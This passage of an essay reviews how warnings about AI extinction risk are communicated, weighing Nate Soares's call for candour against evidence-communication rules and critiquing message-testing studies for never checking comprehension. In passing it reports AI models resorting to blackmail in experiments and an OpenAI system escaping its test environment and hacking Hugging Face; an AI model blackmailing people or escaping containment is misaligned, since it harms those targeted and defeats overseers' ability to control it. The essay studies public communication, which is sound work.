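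Soares calls watered-down warnings useless at best, because they direct attention to the wrong problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners can tell that the speaker is holding something back. His main example is SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, because people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports.

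One example of cowardice given in the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is the claim that AI risk deserves attention even if its probability is very small, because the consequences are so large. The claim is cowardly only when the speaker thinks the probability is substantial. A commenter points out that it also tends to fail, because people often hear that they should worry about a tiny chance of a huge disaster and have learned to ignore such warnings.

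Soares's evidence is mostly praise the book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for a book with such a title. But Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Nobody sent a milder version of the book to a similar group, so we can't tell how much the bluntness contributed. Endorsers' reactions are also a poor guide to what ordinary readers will understand.

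The evidence from politics is no clearer. One of SB 1047's drafters thought the bill failed because it was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it hadn't been frank enough. Soares admits that the outcome fits both views. He also recalls thinking at the time that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation.

A claim can be qualified without being evasive, though his argument is sometimes taken as an objection to every qualification. The title of his own book begins with "if". Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of disaster can plainly say "10%", and would mislead people by saying "we are all going to die". One commenter who liked the essay but didn't believe the book's title suggested that people find the position they do hold with confidence, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

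Other commenters thought that people who speak plainly could go wrong by treating a disputed claim as obvious. A listener who doesn't find it obvious may feel stupid or decide that the speaker is a fanatic. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend a claim is obvious, but thought people who argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% forget that the current AI race would be reckless at either figure. Another commenter replied that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't always honestly say "this should stop", because a badly managed halt might make things worse. That person has to say what kind of halt they want, which takes more than a slogan.

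### Informing without persuading

A group that studies how to communicate evidence gives nearly the opposite advice. In November 2020, Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman, Sander van der Linden, Theresa Marteau and David Spiegelhalter published "Five rules for evidence communication" in *Nature*. Freiberger and Thomas (2023) list the rules in *Be clear, be trustworthy*: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate people against misinformation. The reasoning is that speakers have to try to deserve trust because they can't demand it. Spiegelhalter, Freeman and colleagues (2020) made a similar case in the *Guardian* during the Covid pandemic, when scientists were contradicting one another about lockdowns. They wanted people to look for honesty, competence and a willingness to give all the facts.

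In a column in Horizons, Matthias Egger contrasts these rules with the advice of the marine biologist and film-maker Randy Olson, who told scientists in 2009 to market, dramatise and tell a good story. In Egger's experience, media trainers also tell scientists not to worry if what they say isn't completely correct. *AI 2027* follows some of Olson's advice, but it also presents its forecasts and reasoning next to the story, which is consistent with the five rules.

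The obvious objection to the rules is that they suit a health agency better than someone raising an alarm. A person who thinks that everyone may die wants listeners to act on the risk as well as understand it. A neutral summary can also conceal what its author thinks. If a researcher reports only that some experts say 1% and others 50%, they have followed several of the rules but left out their own view, which may be what the audience most wants to know.

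Soares's advice has a corresponding weakness. Two sincere people can both speak with courage when one puts the risk at 95% and the other puts it at 1%. A listener learns what each believes but not which has better reasons. The rule about the quality of the evidence addresses this problem.

The two approaches agree on more than you would expect from their slogans. In Soares's model sentence for talking to a politician, the speaker says that the senator doesn't have to agree, states their own best understanding, and offers to discuss the reasons. This informs the senator of an opinion and labels it as one. The approaches conflict over what a speaker may leave out. A campaigner might leave out Lifland's doubts about the extinction because they weaken the message, but someone who wants to inform has to mention them if they would matter to the listener.

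### Two tests for a simple version

Soares's test for honest plain speaking is whether the speaker has named the main problem and said how bad they think it is. He distinguishes this from frightening people as much as possible. He thinks even speakers who consider disaster unlikely only because humanity will change course in time should say plainly where the present course leads.

A second test is to imagine that the listener later learns everything the speaker left out. The simplification was honest if the missing information would only add detail, but if most of it would move the listener away from the speaker's conclusion, the speaker was persuading, even if unintentionally.

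The book's title passes the first test because its authors believe it. It does less well on the second, since readers will discover that "it" means superintelligence built with present methods, and that many people who fear AI give the second half a much lower probability. *AI 2027* has trouble with both tests. Readers who knew only the title would move their own date at least a year later once they learned the authors' medians, and the title also suggests more confidence in the date than the authors had. One sentence at the top of the story would have helped: "This is one way it could go, and we think there is about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least this fast."

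## What have tests of AI-risk messages found?

Researchers and campaigners have tested warnings about AI by showing them to people and asking questions afterwards. The results depend heavily on whether testers ask how worried people are, how likely people think a disaster is, which policies they support, or what the warning claimed. Only the last question measures whether people understood the warning, and most testers have not asked it.

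### Reading an argument

In 2024 AI Impacts tested written arguments on about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. Ten arguments gave reasons to worry. The eleventh was a control, framed as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but supporting only the conclusion that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

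Most people didn't change their answer. In the largest round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. With 500 people, that means about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If coin flips had decided the direction of each change, a split at least that uneven would have happened about 7% of the time. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

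The music argument ranked third from the bottom at raising risk estimates but third from the top for being compelling. People may have found it a good argument for the specific claim it made. One participant rated a different argument four out of five, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A speaker who asks an audience whether an argument was convincing therefore learns little about whether anyone now believes the conclusion.

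In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it. When the testers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. This compares two rounds rather than two randomly chosen groups, so it is only suggestive. If the effect is real, a speaker who presents both sides may leave listeners less worried, but those listeners may have understood the argument and found the objections convincing.

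The answer format seems to have affected people's answers more than the arguments did. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. Those with buttons gave much lower probabilities before reading any arguments, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal. Those with sliders changed their answers more often, in both directions. They may have just failed to set the slider to the same place twice, which a tester could easily mistake for a change of mind.

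A smaller test reported far more persuasion, but its design may have inflated the result. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, describes a pilot study in which 100 people, 20 of them his friends and family, each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that it is easy to influence people's views on AI risk, but he didn't measure their views beforehand. He asked whether the text had changed their concern, and offered three answers for an increase and one for a decrease. People who had just read a warning could guess which answer he hoped for. Nobody read a control text either, so we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern after reading about an unrelated topic.

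The two tests also gave different results on whether citing experts helps. In the AI Impacts test, an argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. A commenter pointed out that this was likely because the argument gave the experts' estimate as around 5%. Participants' estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so most of those who trusted the experts should have lowered theirs. A tester who counts only increases as success would score that sensible response as a failure. In Wilson's pilot, the text about experts came second of the four, though the differences between the texts were small enough to be chance.

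### Listening for an hour

People who attend a talk spend much more time on an argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience. The two men surveyed the audience before and after, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180, who completed both surveys.

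The mean estimate of the risk rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%", whose midpoints are 20 points apart. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

| How much they had heard about AI risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
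|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their estimates most, as you would expect if they were hearing the arguments for the first time, and gained the most confidence in their answers. But the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people, and everyone rated their own familiarity after the hour-long talk, which might have changed how much they thought they had known before it.

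The change in the audience's answers was too consistent to be chance, but there was no control group, so we can't tell what caused it. Soares's arguments may have persuaded people. The audience may also have wanted to agree with a speaker they had just spent an hour with, even in an anonymous survey. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares helped write the report.

The question was also conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who answered 70% but thought there was a 50% chance that an intervention would remove the danger would have an overall estimate of 35%. The survey didn't check whether people had noticed the condition.

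### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Critics often object when people describe AI in human terms, saying, for instance, that it thinks, decides or wants things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes readers' views. They gave Americans with no background in computer science seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the readers got a version that described the systems in human terms, for example by saying that nobody understands how the models "think", and the others got a version that described the systems' mechanisms. The whole experiment had a final sample of 815 people.

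The wording made little or no difference. Across 13 measures of people's views, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 and was inconclusive on the other. Speakers probably don't need to worry much about occasionally saying "the system decides". But the articles were neutral explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a warning that AI "wants" to get rid of us.

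Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of 97 people a "doomsday" packet to check that reading could change anyone's views. It contained extracts from a report on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an account of experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards, readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also had less faith in safety testing, where the same ratio was about 37. This second result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after, and everyone saw them in the same order.

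The result was inconclusive for the packet on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to a claim made of a chain of uncertain steps. The packet made people gloomier about AI in general, but the experiment doesn't show whether it made them think any particular disaster was more likely. The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change may come from answering similar questions twice.

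### Making it vivid and personal

For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward led an experiment that campaigners cite when they advise one another to make AI risk vivid. She and her colleagues wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. They showed each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one story, and measured their concern about AI before and after.

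Every story raised concern, and the versions with an individual victim raised it more. Readers also rated those versions as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. That explanation is less certain, because readers may have called a story more vivid because it alarmed them more. All participants read a warning, so the experiment can compare the two kinds of story but can't show how much of the overall rise the stories caused. Studies of charity appeals, where the idea of using a single victim comes from, have produced inconsistent results.

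The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one set in an imagined future. This is encouraging for speakers who want to raise concern about things that haven't happened yet. But readers who feel more concerned after reading about a victim haven't learned how likely such harm is. A commenter on the study similarly said that raising concern is a reasonable aim only if people also come to understand something true.

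*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with an AI program that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about how an event would affect them. The topics were cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. Neither is AI risk, but both are similarly remote from most people's experience. The researchers compared people who used the program with others who read a ready-made story about the same issue and others who used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

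| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attack (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt, against the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close it felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for related policies, against the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for related policies, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

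An effect of 0.36 standard deviations means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who wrote the personal story would feel closer to the issue about 60% of the time. Writing the story made people feel closer to both issues by almost the same amount, but it changed their policy views far more on satellites than on science funding. The researchers had expected this difference because satellite security divides people less. They also asked different policy questions in the two experiments, which makes the effects harder to compare.

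The program assumes the event has happened, so it gives people no information about how likely the event is. To demonstrate it, Ashkinaze and colleagues set it up with a scenario in which gravity stops working, and presumably it could make that feel close too. A personal story about losing control of AI would have the same limitation.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports the largest experiments on AI-risk messages so far, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits,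 or saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between the groups.

If the critics were right, people who saw the catastrophe headlines should have rated present harms as less serious than the control group did. The researchers ran three studies between February and June 2024, and the third repeated measures from the first two. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings of present harms.

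| What people rated | First result | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely present harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How big their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in the last row looks like distraction, and it didn't reappear in the larger study. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, that fall just missed the usual threshold for significance, and only the rise of 0.18 passed it. The catastrophe headlines did have a small effect, raising people's ratings of AI's capability of causing catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

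This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that each reader has a fixed amount of concern and that concern about extinction leaves less for other risks. But people rated each risk separately, so they could be concerned about all of them, whereas a newspaper editor with one front page or a government with one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

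The question about capability also blurred the difference between what AI could do and what it will do, by asking people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Reporters blurred the same difference when they wrote of a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. People then rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms to occur within ten years, but rated the impact of the two about the same if they did occur. Probably few people think discrimination is as bad as extinction, but a scale that stops at ten leaves little room to show the difference.

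### The case for speaking of near harms

If people already worry more about present harms, a campaign could start with those. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it should. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and want rules that reduce the risks of AI, including extinction. They reason that governments act when voters care about an issue, but voters rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment, and years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't changed that.

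They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death and respond to them by defending their existing beliefs. They underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a story like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. And they find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own lives, unlike losing a job or having a child become attached to a chatbot. In the organisers' survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

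In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call them all excellent. But it can't show whether any of them work, since some message has to come last even if all are effective. Nobody checked whether the top-ranked messages led people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence could drag down a theme's average. Trippenbach and colleagues say this happened to the mental health theme, because of a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the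 speaker doubt reality. The existential messages may have had the same problem.

The other experiments fit parts of their argument. Hoes and Gilardi also found that people think present harms are more likely than catastrophe. But warnings about catastrophe made people in those experiments slightly more concerned, whereas the theory about avoiding death might suggest that people would reject them. Newcomers at Harvard also raised their estimates after an hour of argument about extinction. The theory may still be partly right, because all of those people had agreed to read or listen, and people may scroll past a warning about death when nobody is paying them to read it. The theory is harder to reconcile with polls in which many people accept the possibility of catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports a survey, co-sponsored by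 a group that campaigns for AI regulation, in which about three in five likely voters in three states agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival.

The argument also has a gap that no message test could fill. A campaign about jobs and children might win laws on those issues that do nothing to limit how much autonomy operators give AI systems or to ensure that someone could stop the systems in time. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure over everyday harms to create demand for broader measures, which may happen, but they give no evidence for it from AI policy. Talking only about jobs when one's main fear is extinction also lacks candour, and fails Soares's test of naming the main problem.

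### Starting near and ending far

A campaigner could avoid that choice by putting both kinds of danger in one message. In July and August 2026, the market research firm Engagious tested such a script on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to register their reactions moment by moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends beginning with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing a recent incident, then future catastrophes, and ending with specific regulations.

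According to Engagious, describing a real incident made the script more persuasive. In the first round, the script supported the catastrophic risks by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the firm replaced them with the story of how an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They took the future dangers seriously instead of dismissing them as scaremongering.

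A real incident is better evidence than a famous name, but it supports only part of the chain. The Hugging Face incident bears on whether AI systems do things their makers didn't intend, which is the third step of the invented chain. If a listener raised that step from 50% to 70% because of the story, the overall probability would rise from 9.6% to about 13%. The incident is much weaker evidence on whether people would fail to stop a far more capable system. The participants apparently didn't separate these questions. Engagious reports that they came to find the future problems in general plausible and began talking about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the new script had mentioned science fiction.

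Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to explain the chain at all. It also means that support for regulation is a poor measure of whether people understood the chain.

The published summary doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants. It also gives no scores, so readers can't judge how large the "sizable" effect was. The firm made other changes to the script between rounds, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Focus groups are also a poor basis for numbers. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready* (2026), about other groups that Engagious helped to run, warned that such results aren't a scientific poll. The groups are most useful for learning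 which objections people raise, much like the open conversations in the mental-models method.

### Who asked people to repeat the claim?

| Test | People | Compared with | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | About 570 | A control argument and people's earlier answers | Stated probability, how compelling the argument was |
| Wilson | 100 | Three other warnings | Self-reported change in concern and policy support |
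| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 | People's earlier answers | Stated probability, confidence, priority |
| Hou and colleagues, doomsday packet | 97 | People's earlier answers | Views on AI and safety testing |
| Ward | 1,794 | A version with statistics | Concern |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 1,901 | A ready-made story and unrelated writing | Closeness, policy support |
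| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | No headlines | Ratings of capability, likelihood and impact |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Other messages | Preference between messages |
| Engagious | Not stated | An earlier script | Reactions, policy support |

None of these tests asked people to restate a claim with several steps, and apparently no other published test of an AI-risk message has done so. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument but didn't ask them to explain it.

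Hou and colleagues came closest. After each article, their readers answered three multiple-choice questions without being able to look back. Of the 100 people who read the doomsday packet, 97 got at least seven of the nine right. This shows that people paid to read a few pages can remember what was in them. But the questions were about facts, such as what happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay and what Hinton is best known for. One was about the meaning of "goal drift", an idea that a chain might include. None covered what would have to happen before people lost control, or how likely the writers thought that was. The researchers also used the test to exclude careless readers, not to compare how well people understood different texts.

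Without such a question, we can't interpret even the clearest results. A newcomer at Harvard who moved from 50% to 70% may have followed every step of Soares's argument, or may have forgotten the steps and trusted the speaker. An AI Impacts participant who didn't move may have understood the argument and rejected it, or may not have understood it.

A better test would be fairly simple to run. The tester would give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same chained claim, such as one with percentages and one with counts, and then use teach-back to see who could explain it. Two people would mark the answers without knowing which version each participant had read. If 50% of people could restate one version and 60% the other, the tester would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people who spent about three minutes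 each. At that rate, 770 people would cost about $1,200, though a longer text with written answers might cost several times as much.
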